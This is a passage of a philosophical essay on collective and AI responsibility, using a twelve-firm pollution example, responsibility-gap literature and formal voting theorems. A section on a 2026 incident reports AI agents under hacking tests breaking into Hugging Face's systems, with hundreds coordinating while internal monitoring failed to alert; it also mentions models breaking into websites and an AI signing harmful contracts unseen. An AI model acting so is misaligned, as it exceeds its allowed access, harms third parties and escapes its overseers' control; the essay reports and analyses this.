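### Is a production web a group agent?

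Each of the twelve firms could probably qualify as a group agent, since each has a board with rules for making decisions. List has applied the idea of group agency to AI elsewhere, but the firms need only their human boards to qualify.

The network is a harder case because from outside it can look like one thing with one aim. It keeps producing, it replaces suppliers that drop out, and it could survive the loss of any one firm, much as Cooper's club survives changes of membership. List also defines a simple agent broadly, as anything that has a representation of how things are, a goal and the ability to act on both, and he counts thermostats as agents.

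But we can explain the network's behaviour by competition between separate firms, without assuming that the network has any aim. The freight firm carries parts because the parts firm pays it, and we can explain the other eleven firms in a similar way. List's argument that group agents are real only works where we cannot explain events without them. The network even more clearly fails his further conditions for blame. It has no meeting, vote or office through which it could judge that the harm was wrong, and no way to make all twelve firms act on such a judgement. Judged by French's features, it has contracts and divided tasks but no mechanism for choosing a common course of action.

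This could change if the firms set up an association that made binding decisions by vote. The association could then be a group agent, and we could blame it for voting to carry on. Firms that wanted to avoid that blame would have a reason not to create an association. List's licensing idea could close this loophole if the law applied it to networks as well as companies. Firms could then become this dependent on one another only if they also had a way to decide and act together. In the example, no such rule exists, and the network is just twelve group agents doing business.

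### Strangers who could have organised

Virginia Held argued in a 1970 article, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, that people with no common organisation can be to blame together. Strangers in a subway car who see one passenger beating another might each fail to stop it alone, but could stop it together. If it is obvious what they should do, Held thinks we can blame them for not doing it. If it isn't obvious, as when bystanders disagree about how to free a man trapped under rubble, she thinks we can still blame them for not forming a group that could decide.

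Held thought that when a random collection is responsible, each member is too, though perhaps to very different degrees. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) raises a problem for this. In Schmid's version, the attacker is too strong for any one passenger, but two could stop him. You call the police and ask the others to join you, but they all look away. The passengers have failed as a group, and you are one of them, but you did everything you could and don't deserve any of the blame.

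Schmid's solution is to ask whether the passengers were jointly aware of what was happening and of what they should do together. If they were, they failed as a group, but the personal blame falls on those who refused. If you think another passenger hasn't noticed, your first duty is to make sure he has. This condition is useful for the twelve firms, whose twelve managers might each privately know that the network is ruining the water supply while supposing that the others don't. Their first duty would then be to tell one another.

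Petersson would blame fewer people than Held. He imagines a victim trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair who did not lift it is causally involved in the death, including pairs on the other side of the world, so causal involvement alone is not enough to make someone guilty. We blame the people who could have helped and knowingly chose not to, and Petersson adds that they must have seen themselves as part of a group that could act. This condition may be too generous to the managers. A manager who never thinks of the twelve firms as a group, perhaps because it is more comfortable not to, would escape blame for the joint failure.

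Stanley Bates replied to Held in 1971 that her strangers are not really random, since they face the same emergency and can talk to each other. The same is true of the twelve boards, which already negotiate contracts with one another and could order a halt with nine votes. Most of the millions of customers will never meet, and they have no agreed way to make a decision. Held's argument is therefore much more plausible for the boards than for the public.

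Schmid discusses an example by Sara Rachel Chant that is harder for Held's view. Three people hold each other at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst, and saving the child would take the last sip of water from all three flasks. Chant thinks that no individual is to blame for not lowering his gun, yet the three together are responsible for the child's death. Competition between firms is a little like this, because whichever firm stops first loses out. But a board that halts would lose $2bn rather than its members' lives, and boards can negotiate a joint halt without first putting themselves in danger.

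### A duty to form a group

Held's argument is about blame after the event, while Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), asks what people ought to do beforehand. She starts from the idea that only moral agents can have duties to act, and only to do things they are able to do. A crowd is not an agent, and no individual can do a task that needs an organised group. So if no such group exists, nobody seems to have a duty to do the task. Collins argues that individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming a group, which would then have the duty to do it.

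Stephanie Collins's 2019 book *Group Duties* divides groups into three kinds. Combinations have neither shared goals nor a procedure for deciding together. Coalitions have shared goals but no procedure. Collectives have a procedure, and only they can have duties as groups, as Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of the book. Members of a combination should do the best they can given what they expect others to do. Members of a coalition should do their part in a good joint pattern of action, presuming that the others will do theirs.

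Whether the firms are a combination or a coalition changes what the freight manager should do. Suppose she thinks each of the other firms has a 30% chance of halting. If the twelve firms are a combination, she should weigh up halting alone. By Kagan's method, that is not worth the cost at those odds, so she should carry on while looking for better options. If they are a coalition, she should ask what the twelve should do together. Society is $96bn better off if all of them halt than if none do, so she should halt as her part of that.

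Even then, the firms need a procedure for choosing which of them halt. The best pattern is for nine to halt and three to carry on, which is worth another $6bn. Without a procedure, four boards might each assume that their firm is one of the three. Only eight firms would then halt, one too few to end the harm.

It is also unclear which kind of group the firms are. They compete, so they look like a combination, but some directors at several firms may all want the harm to stop, and those directors look like a coalition within it. Schwenkenbecher's *The Epistemology of Group Duties* criticises the classification along these lines, saying that it promises clarity but doesn't always deliver it. She would start with what people know, which lets a group's obligations change more easily. On an approach like hers, one frank conversation between the directors could change what they ought to do, without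 their setting up a new organisation. This fits the example better, but it also makes the duty easier to avoid, since a director can stay out of the conversation.

### Iris Marion Young and shared responsibility

Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model with sweatshops in mind. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she noted that shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments can all act within accepted rules and still together produce terrible working conditions. Blame is appropriate when a particular person did wrong, such as a factory owner who locked the fire exits, but it is less useful when the harm comes from the normal working of a system. In that case, Young argued, everyone who contributes to the system shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others.

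She offered four considerations to help people work out how much they should do and where. A person's power is their ability to influence the process. Their privilege is how much they benefit from it, and so how easily they can bear a change. Their interest is what they stand to gain if things improve, so victims share the responsibility too. Their collective ability is how well they can use existing organisations, such as unions, churches or shareholder associations.

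Among the people connected to the twelve firms, directors and regulators have the most power, and the investors who divide the $24bn of gains have the most privilege. Families whose wells are running dry have the greatest interest in change, which may make them the most reliable campaigners. But it is hard to tell them that they share responsibility for a network that is poisoning them, even though Young did not mean that they are to blame.

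Young wanted to keep this responsibility separate from guilt, because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves rather than act. In her foreword to Young's later book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that if a person had a responsibility to act and did nothing for years, it is hard to see why she is not to blame. Nussbaum seems right, because a duty that nobody can ever be at fault for neglecting would give a busy investor very little reason to act on it.

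### Whom each view would charge with the halt

| View | Who has a duty in the example | To do what | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can be responsible (French, List and Pettit) | Each of the twelve firms | Stop its own harmful operation | Very, but halting one firm prevents none of the $120bn |
| Only individuals can be responsible (Lewis, Narveson) | Directors and managers, one by one | Vote for a halt, or refuse to take part | Very, with the same limit |
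| Strangers can be to blame for not organising (Held) | Mainly the twelve boards | Agree on a way to decide together | The task is clear, but not who should call the first meeting |
| Individuals must help to form a group (Collins) | Anyone who could help to create a body able to halt nine firms | Take the next step towards it | Depends on what the others are likely to do |
| Everyone in the process shares responsibility (Young) | Directors, officials, investors, customers and victims | Work with others to change the rules | Each person decides what to do |

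None of these views makes it anyone's job to order nine firms to halt, because in the example nobody is able to do it. Held's and Collins's arguments come closest, since they imply that people should create a body that could. A director of the freight firm could start by inviting the other boards to a meeting, and a regulator could draft a law, but each could reasonably ask why they should be the one to act.

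Once a body had authority over at least nine firms, it would be much easier to say who should halt the network. French and List could hold the body itself responsible if it failed to act. Lewis and Narveson would instead want to know who was in charge of it.

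## What autonomous AI adds to the problem

The twelve firms could do the same $120bn of harm, and have the same trouble ending it, if all their staff were human. Now suppose the freight manager lets an AI system choose routes, set prices and sign contracts. Over several months it signs contracts to carry water away from a river that farms depend on, without her choosing them or knowing about them. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame in a case like this, even with only one firm and one manager.

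### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about "learning automata", machines that change how they behave as they gain experience. His argument has five steps:

1. When a machine does harm, we usually hold its maker or operator responsible.
2. This is fair only if they had control over the machine, which means knowing how it would behave and being able to make it behave differently.
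3. A learning machine keeps changing its own rules as it works, so its makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
4. They therefore lack the control that would make it fair to blame them.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

A responsibility void comes from how several people's choices combine, whereas a responsibility gap can arise with just one person and one machine. An AI-run economy could have both. Each manager could say in her defense that she didn't foresee what her system did and that her firm made no difference to the outcome.

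The third step is the weakest, because "what it will do" can mean either a specific act or a general kind of act. Nobody at the freight firm could have predicted that the system would pick that river in that month. But a manager who tells a system to win as many contracts as possible, and never checks the cargo, can expect it to accept some harmful contracts. Thompson's reply to the executive who did not foresee her drilling team's mistake applies to this manager too.

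Matthias could reply that the manager used a lawful product in the normal way and took the usual care. In that case the gap is real but fairly small, because it covers only the kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Once such a harm has happened, later managers have reason to expect harms like it.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is really several problems, and that machine learning is only one of the causes, alongside older ones such as the problem of many hands.

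| Gap | What is missing | In the freight firm |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody intended the damage, and nobody was clearly careless |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand their own conduct and explain it to one another | The manager cannot tell the farmers why her firm took the contracts |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | A regulator that used AI to approve the contracts cannot explain the approval |
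| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Nobody at the firm thinks that watching the river is their job |

Only the gap in active responsibility concerns the duty to halt, because it is forward-looking. This gap can remain even if the other three close. An inquiry held years after the river ran dry might fairly blame the manager and get a full explanation from her, while other firms might still have nobody watching their rivers.

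The two accountability gaps matter indirectly, since people are unlikely to halt something they cannot follow. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to one AI agent, which divides it among thousands of others, until no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) listed six things that an investigator needs from a decision record, such as the logic of the decision and whether a person overrode it. He concluded that systems that follow fixed rules supply five of the six by design, while systems of AI agents supply none in full. He inferred this from how such systems operate and did not test it on real ones.

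Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control". A system meets this standard if it responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The freight manager could learn her system's limits and meet the second condition for her firm, and the other eleven managers could do the same for theirs, but still nobody would understand the whole network or be responsible for it.

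### Replies to Matthias

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no such gap. He sees responsibility as a practice flexible enough to include new technologies. If a system does harm, we can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off without first deciding whether a machine can deserve blame. His argument applies to a halt, which is a form of correction, but a person still has to carry it out, and each manager can correct only her own firm's system.

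Peter Königs (2022) challenged people who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. Most people don't find it troubling that nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, and a government can compensate the victims without finding a culprit. Königs thought he could answer both the worry that gaps have bad consequences and a separate worry about the laws of war.

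I think he is right that having nobody to blame is not a disaster in itself. The worry about consequences is harder to dismiss for the twelve firms, because fear of blame is one of the few things that might move a board to halt. If managers expect an inquiry to accept "the system did it", they have less reason to look at what the system is doing. An article on AIhub similarly argues that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and decided to use it.

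Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that when harm occurs, either no one is to blame, as in many accidents, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real danger is a "control gap". People should build autonomous machines that pose only morally acceptable risks, and a machine has a control gap if it doesn't control its own behaviour well enough to meet that standard.

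This question is more useful for anyone considering a halt, because it gives a reason to stop a machine before anyone has settled whom to blame. However, testing machines one at a time could miss the harm from a network. Suppose a river can safely lose 100 million litres a day, and each of the twelve firms takes 10 million. Each firm's system looks acceptable alone, but together they take 120 million. Someone would have to test the whole network, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument would then need to apply to something that no manufacturer built.

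In a 2021 paper, Christian List extended his account of group agents, such as companies, to AI. Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, so he tentatively suggests that an AI system could be responsible for its actions if it met conditions like those for a company. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

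The second option would ensure that someone pays for the damage to the river, though that person may have no power over the other eleven firms. The first option is more relevant to a halt. If all twelve firms used systems that could recognise serious harm and refuse to take part in it, nine of the systems might stop without waiting for nine boards to decide. We don't yet know whether anyone can build such systems reliably, and a network that halted by mistake could also do great harm.

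Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain use medieval English animal law as a model for classifying AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a pet dog, and a dangerous one that an owner controls needs closer regulation. In medieval England, wolves were dangerous and beyond anyone's control, and people set out to eliminate them. A production web whose directors had lost control of it would closely resemble a wolf. Classifying it as one would justify a halt but would not appoint anyone to carry it out.

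### Hilbert's layers of human choice

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, rejects the idea that machine learning separates what a system does from what people chose. Martin Hilbert studies communication and computational social science at the University of California, Davis, and his article appeared in the journal PNAS. Before a system can learn anything, he argues, a person has to specify what it should optimise. This is true even of "unsupervised" learning, where a researcher still picks the objective. He divides the choices into five layers:

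- **Layer 0:** investors and developers choose the system's objective.
- **Layer 1:** developers choose the training data and shape how the system tends to behave.
- **Layer 2:** a company decides where to use the system, for whom and with what safeguards.
- **Layer 3:** users give it instructions.
- **Layer 4:** users and operators watch what it does and correct it.

For each layer, a court would ask whether the conduct was intentional under some description, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. Hilbert uses dice to explain how people can be responsible for outputs they didn't choose. A company that makes a six-sided die chooses the range of possible numbers, but not the number that comes up. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the company can work out the chance and warn people. A language model is like a die with an enormous number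 of sides. On this view, its developer is responsible for the risks built into the range of outputs, even though nobody chose the particular words.

This is a good answer to the third step of Matthias's argument. Hilbert also concedes four weaknesses in existing law: it is hard to divide liability among the many people who build one system, to prove fault inside an opaque model, and to deal with harms that appear only after release, and lawsuits are slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more doubtful about the law as a whole, calling the suitability of existing liability rules uncertain, partly because harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices. Hilbert declares that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, so he is not a detached judge of whether such cases should succeed.

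He thinks the chain from human choices to AI outputs would break only if a system replaced all its inherited goals with its own, and that no existing system can do this. When one AI system trains or directs another, the chain becomes longer but does not break.

The chain can stay intact in the production web, though. An inquiry could trace the contracts for the freight system and the other eleven systems back through every layer. But nobody chose an objective for the network, so it has no Layer 0. Its Layer 4 is also empty, because each operator watches one system. An inquiry using Hilbert's method would identify hundreds of people who contributed to the harm and might still find nobody who was supposed to be watching the river. Hilbert does not have this sort of case in mind, and he describes talk of AI ending the world as overblown.

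### The moral crumple zone

Tracing responsibility also takes time and money, and the easiest person to find is usually the one closest to the accident. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, but this protects the technology and the companies behind it at the operator's expense.

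One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the control-room operators, although a light on their panel had led them to believe that an open valve was closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but in a situation that other people had designed.

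The freight manager could easily become a moral crumple zone, because farmers can find her name and address, while the developers who trained her system may be in another country. She may deserve some blame for failing to check the contracts, but investigators who stop with her will overlook the vendor that sold the same system to all twelve firms. Autonomous AI can therefore lead people to mistakenly excuse everyone because the machine did it, or to mistakenly blame one person for nearly all of what happened.

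Elish's idea also raises a problem for the stop authority. A government could make an official responsible for halting the network but give her only a small office and no reliable information about the firms. If the harm continued, everyone would know whom to blame, even though appointing her had not made a halt more likely.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy nobody can divide responsibility satisfactorily among individuals. They set four requirements, which they call axioms:

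- **Attributability:** only someone whose action affected the outcome can have a share of responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The participants include AI agents as well as people, so the theorem doesn't depend on a refusal to hold machines responsible.

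The theorem depends on a feedback loop between humans and AI. For example, a doctor might review an AI system's recommendation and send back a correction, which changes what the system recommends next. If officials review AI advice but the system does not adapt to their response in the same round of decisions, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the system is.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how much it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the score of the least autonomous AI agent in a loop of *n* participants. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the joint result with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second axiom, nobody's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − *a* either, so all the shares together come to at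 most *n* × (1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold they call the Accountability Horizon, this total is less than 1 and the shares cannot add up to 100%.

One of their invented examples is a trading operation with ten people and eight AI agents, whose smallest loop has three participants. The threshold is therefore about 0.67. The operation's autonomy score is 0.621, so each participant in the loop can bear up to 37.9% of the responsibility. Together the three can bear up to 113.7%, enough to cover all of it. If the score rises to 0.7, each can bear at most 30%, and a tenth of the responsibility is left over. An invented hospital with the same size of loop scores 0.175, well below the threshold.

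Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 synthetic collectives, each with five humans and five AI agents linked at random. In every one, responsibility was fully divisible below the threshold, and above it some was always left over if there was a human-AI loop. This test could hardly have failed, because they calculated the threshold and the leftover share from the same formula. They say that the experiments check only whether the model is consistent with itself, and that it has yet to be tested on real systems.

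They call their theorem "more conditional" than Kenneth Arrow's proof about voting systems because it holds only within a specific formal model. The model assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part aligned with humans and an independent part, although they argue that a weaker condition would be enough. It also assumes that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, which excludes something like a runaway market, and that a participant can foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if their action affects it.

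The axioms are easier to dispute than these assumptions. Suppose a drunk driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on her way home, and she does. By the second axiom, her share of the responsibility is at most 0.1%. If nobody else contributed, nobody is responsible for the other 99.9%, so two of the axioms conflict even without AI or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below the threshold by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 100%, which the driver's does not. Most of us would instead reject the second axiom and say that she is fully responsible because she knowingly took the risk. Hilbert's dice example supports the same conclusion.

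The fourth axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. But the mayor's two assassins are both fully responsible, so their shares come to 200%. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

The theorem also has little direct bearing on a production web. It shows that some type of outcome in a loop will have responsibility left over, but that outcome need not be the $120bn of harm. The theorem no longer applies once no humans remain in the loops, as in the late stages of Critch's story. It also covers only how responsibility for outcomes is divided, not who has the job of ending them.

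Still, it describes the choice facing a company whose systems are past the threshold. The company can reduce their autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or name an overseer who neither affected the outcome nor could have foreseen it. The third option assigns all the responsibility by making the overseer a moral crumple zone.

### Who answered for the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*; OpenAI's technical report; and, for May and June, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

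| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees a warning sign in the models' behaviour |
| June | An alert does not stop the testing |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's internal monitoring raises an alert |
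| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face found the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally, but according to dates the company gave later, that alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

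OpenAI accepted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and ten days after the compromise began, which is quick by the standards of corporate disasters. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Matthias, because the company took responsibility even though its developers had not expected their models to do this. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. It didn't matter much which of the 700 did what, since one company had been running all of them. If the agents had belonged to twelve firms, each firm could have spent those ten days checking whether the attacking agents were its own.

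OpenAI's statement did not name anyone as responsible. CyberScoop reported that the company later attributed the attack to a systemic failure of alignment and security. This may be accurate, but Thompson would ask who could have changed the system and did not.

Accepting responsibility also had milder consequences for OpenAI than it might have. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but was not taking legal action for the time being. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing, but that the law currently treats AI agents very differently. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, thought the next company would find it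 harder to claim surprise, because after one such incident it should be easier to prove that another was foreseeable.

That next case was already public, because on 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, had disclosed that three of its models broke into three websites during tests. By October, McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* described a series of attacks on companies and government sites by models from several developers, all without the developers' knowledge. It also described growing calls for legal responsibility.

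OpenAI did much worse before the attack than after it. About six weeks passed between the warning sign in late May and the compromise of Hugging Face. According to Forlini, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The people who saw the warning sign may have had no power to stop the test, or they may have had it and assumed the decision belonged to someone else. Either way, this looks like a gap in active responsibility. During the attack, Hugging Face knew something was wrong but could protect only its own systems, while OpenAI could have shut down every agent but did not know it needed to.

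## Who had the power to stop it

OpenAI alone could have ended the attack on Hugging Face, but no single board in the twelve-firm example can end the harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed exact tests for whether a person is responsible for something that several people caused. Under one of these tests, nobody is responsible for the $120bn of harm, while under another, all twelve firms are.

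### Two tests of responsibility

Both tests assume that a person is responsible for what happened only if she could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its usual wording in a 1969 paper that argued against it, but many people who build formal models have adopted it anyway. The tests differ over what "could have done otherwise" means.

Under the strict test, a person is responsible for an outcome if at some point she had a course of action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao (2025) use this test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, and they write "responsibility gap" where other authors write "responsibility void".

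The strict test can give odd results. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry too heavy to stop ran into him. By then the lorry driver could not have avoided the collision, but the uncle could have by driving on. So the uncle is responsible on the strict test, although he drove more carefully than most people. The lorry driver could have left more room earlier, but the model only starts when the light changes.

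The weaker test comes from Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*. It has two conditions for anyone capable of making her own choices:

- **She was a cause of the outcome.** To decide this they use the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Suppose three walkers lift a tree off an injured jogger and two would have been enough. Each walker is a necessary member of a pair that could have done it, so each is a cause of the rescue.
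- **She had an option that was less likely to make her a cause.** Let ρ(*s*) be the chance, given her beliefs about the others, that action *s* will not be a cause of the outcome. Braham and van Hees call this the action's avoidance potential. If she did *s* but could have done *t*, and ρ(*t*) is greater than ρ(*s*), she meets the condition.

This test requires only that she had a better chance of staying out of the outcome, even if she could not have prevented it.

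### The twelve firms on each test

Suppose all twelve firms carry on. On the strict test, the freight firm is responsible only if it could have ended the harm whatever the other eleven did. It could not, because eight others would also have had to halt. The same is true of every other firm, so nobody is responsible. There are 4,096 possible combinations of the twelve boards' choices to halt or carry on, and 3,797 of them leave the harm in place. If the boards choose at the same time, nobody is responsible on this test in any of those 3,797 cases.

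On the weaker test, any four running firms form a sufficient set, and each of the four is necessary to it. Every firm, including the freight firm, is therefore a cause. There are 495 possible sets of four, and each firm belongs to 165 of them.

The freight firm also had a better option, which was to halt. A firm that halts is never a cause of the harm, so ρ(halt) is 100%. If the freight firm's manager thinks each other firm is 50% likely to halt, ρ(carry on) is only 3.3%, because her firm avoids being a cause only if at least nine of the other eleven halt. Even if she thinks each is 90% likely to halt, ρ(carry on) is 91%, still lower than ρ(halt). So the freight firm and the other eleven are all responsible. Whenever the harm lasts, the firms that carried on are the ones responsible, provided they had some reason to think they might be contributing to it.

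This proviso leaves room for what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void, where everyone has a false but justified belief. For example, each of the twelve boards might have seen convincing but forged halt orders from nine other firms. Each would be certain that the harm was about to end, so it would see no risk in carrying on. All twelve would then carry on, and nobody would be responsible. Braham and van Hees think the conditions for this are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they are less confident about other settings.

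For judging blame, the weaker test is clearly better. On the strict test, neither of the mayor's two assassins is responsible for her death, because either bullet alone would have killed her. But only the strict test measures the power to end the harm single-handedly. Blaming all twelve firms doesn't identify anyone who could have stopped the network if told to.

### Does it help to decide in turn?

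One way to remove a responsibility void is to have people choose in order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a man and a woman to wear the same colour at the opening ceremony, but the three dress separately and each wears a different colour. The organisers disqualify them, and on the strict test nobody is responsible. If Bob and Charles had dressed first and Ann last, she could always have matched one of them, so she alone would have been responsible.

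This works because Ann can rescue the team whatever the men have done. The last of the twelve firms usually has no such power. Suppose the boards announce their decisions in order and the first four carry on. The remaining eight boards can then do nothing to prevent the harm. None of the first four could have prevented it alone either, since each needed eight later boards to halt as well, so the void remains.

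Taking turns makes a difference only when exactly eight of the first eleven firms halt. The twelfth can then end the harm by halting, and it is responsible if it doesn't. The twelfth firm fails to halt in this situation in 165 of the 3,797 harmful combinations, or about 4%.

### Two factories and two signatures

The same problem can arise with only two people. In the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's example, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. Jiang and Naumov compare this with clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a petition, so an innocent prisoner dies if either refuses.

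| How many of the two act to prevent the harm | Factories | Clemency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The fish die, and both factories are responsible | The prisoner dies, and nobody is responsible |
| One | The fish live | The prisoner dies, and nobody is responsible |
| Both | The fish live | The prisoner lives |

Either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, but the prisoner could be saved only if the board and the governor both supported the petition. Having them decide in turn solves only part of this problem. In practice the board goes first, and if it refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board can also truthfully say that its support would not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. Somebody is responsible only if the board supports the petition and the governor then rejects it.

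We might instead hold the board and the governor responsible because each did something that guaranteed the prisoner's death. Jiang and Naumov mention this alternative, which logicians call "seeing to it" that something happens. It makes it more natural to hold someone responsible for a refusal, but it doesn't give the board or the governor the power to save the prisoner.

Now suppose a law allows a regulator and a minister to halt the twelve firms. They decide without knowing each other's choice. There are at least three ways to write the rule:

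| Rule | Responsible if the harm continues | Responsible if they order a halt and it proves a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One of them decides | That person | That person |
| Either signature is enough | Both | Neither |
| Both must sign | Neither | Both |

Requiring two signatures is a familiar way to prevent rash decisions. Naumov and Tao describe the rule for launching America's Minuteman II missiles, under which the President must first authorise a launch and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. On the strict test, all three are responsible for a launch and none for a failure to launch. This is sensible when the main danger is that somebody acts. A two-signature rule would suit the twelve firms badly, because the main danger there is inaction and the rule would leave nobody responsible for it.

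If either signature is enough to stop the harm, somebody is always responsible for letting it go on. But both people are responsible, and each can blame the other, which Jiang and Naumov call a "circle of blame". Each may also wait for the other to sign.

### Why it comes down to one person

Naumov and Tao proved that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has already happened, a procedure has no voids if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, however events unfold, there is some point at which one person can guarantee a yes and can also guarantee a no. That person may differ from case to case. The first rule in the table is therefore the only kind of solution for these decisions.

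It is easy to see why an elected dictatorship has no voids, because whatever happens, somebody could have guaranteed the opposite. The other direction takes a few steps:

1. At any given moment, two people cannot both have the power to force opposite outcomes.
2. Take the first moment at which anybody can force anything. Suppose a regulator can then force a halt but cannot force the firms to be left running.
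3. She forces the halt. The others can act so that she never gains the power to prevent it. As long as she can force a halt, nobody else can prevent one either, and before that moment nobody could force anything.
4. So the halt happens and nobody, including her, could have prevented it. This is a void.

The same argument applies if the only outcome she can force is that the firms keep running. To avoid its conclusion, she must be able to force either outcome.

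"Dictator" here is a technical term for someone with power over a single question. A dam manager who can open or close a gate as she sees fit is a dictator over that gate. Still, the theorem has awkward consequences for a stop authority. Suppose the twelve boards agree to elect an arbiter with the power to halt them all. If the vote deadlocks and no arbiter takes office, nobody has that power and the void returns, so the agreement needs a default arbiter.

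Appeals raise a similar problem. If a court can cancel an official's order to halt but cannot order a halt itself, the official is in the same position as the clemency board. When she refuses to act, she can say that the court might have cancelled her order anyway. Letting the court review refusals and order a halt itself would close this responsibility void, but it would also make the court the real stop authority.

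A third consequence concerns panels. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question herself or hand it to three colleagues who vote by secret ballot. No committee member can force the result, so none of them is responsible. The dean is responsible even for decisions she hands over, because she could have made them herself. A minister who asks a panel of experts whether to halt the firms also stays responsible, but if the law gives the final say to the panel alone, nobody is.

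It is also hard to avoid the opposite problem, in which several people share responsibility and each blames the others. A companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), proves that when people act in turn, only an elected dictatorship can avoid this too. With just two people, one of them must have the power to decide from the start. But some elected dictatorships still leave responsibility shared. The US Congress counts as a dictator because it can kill a bill or pass it over the President's veto. Yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

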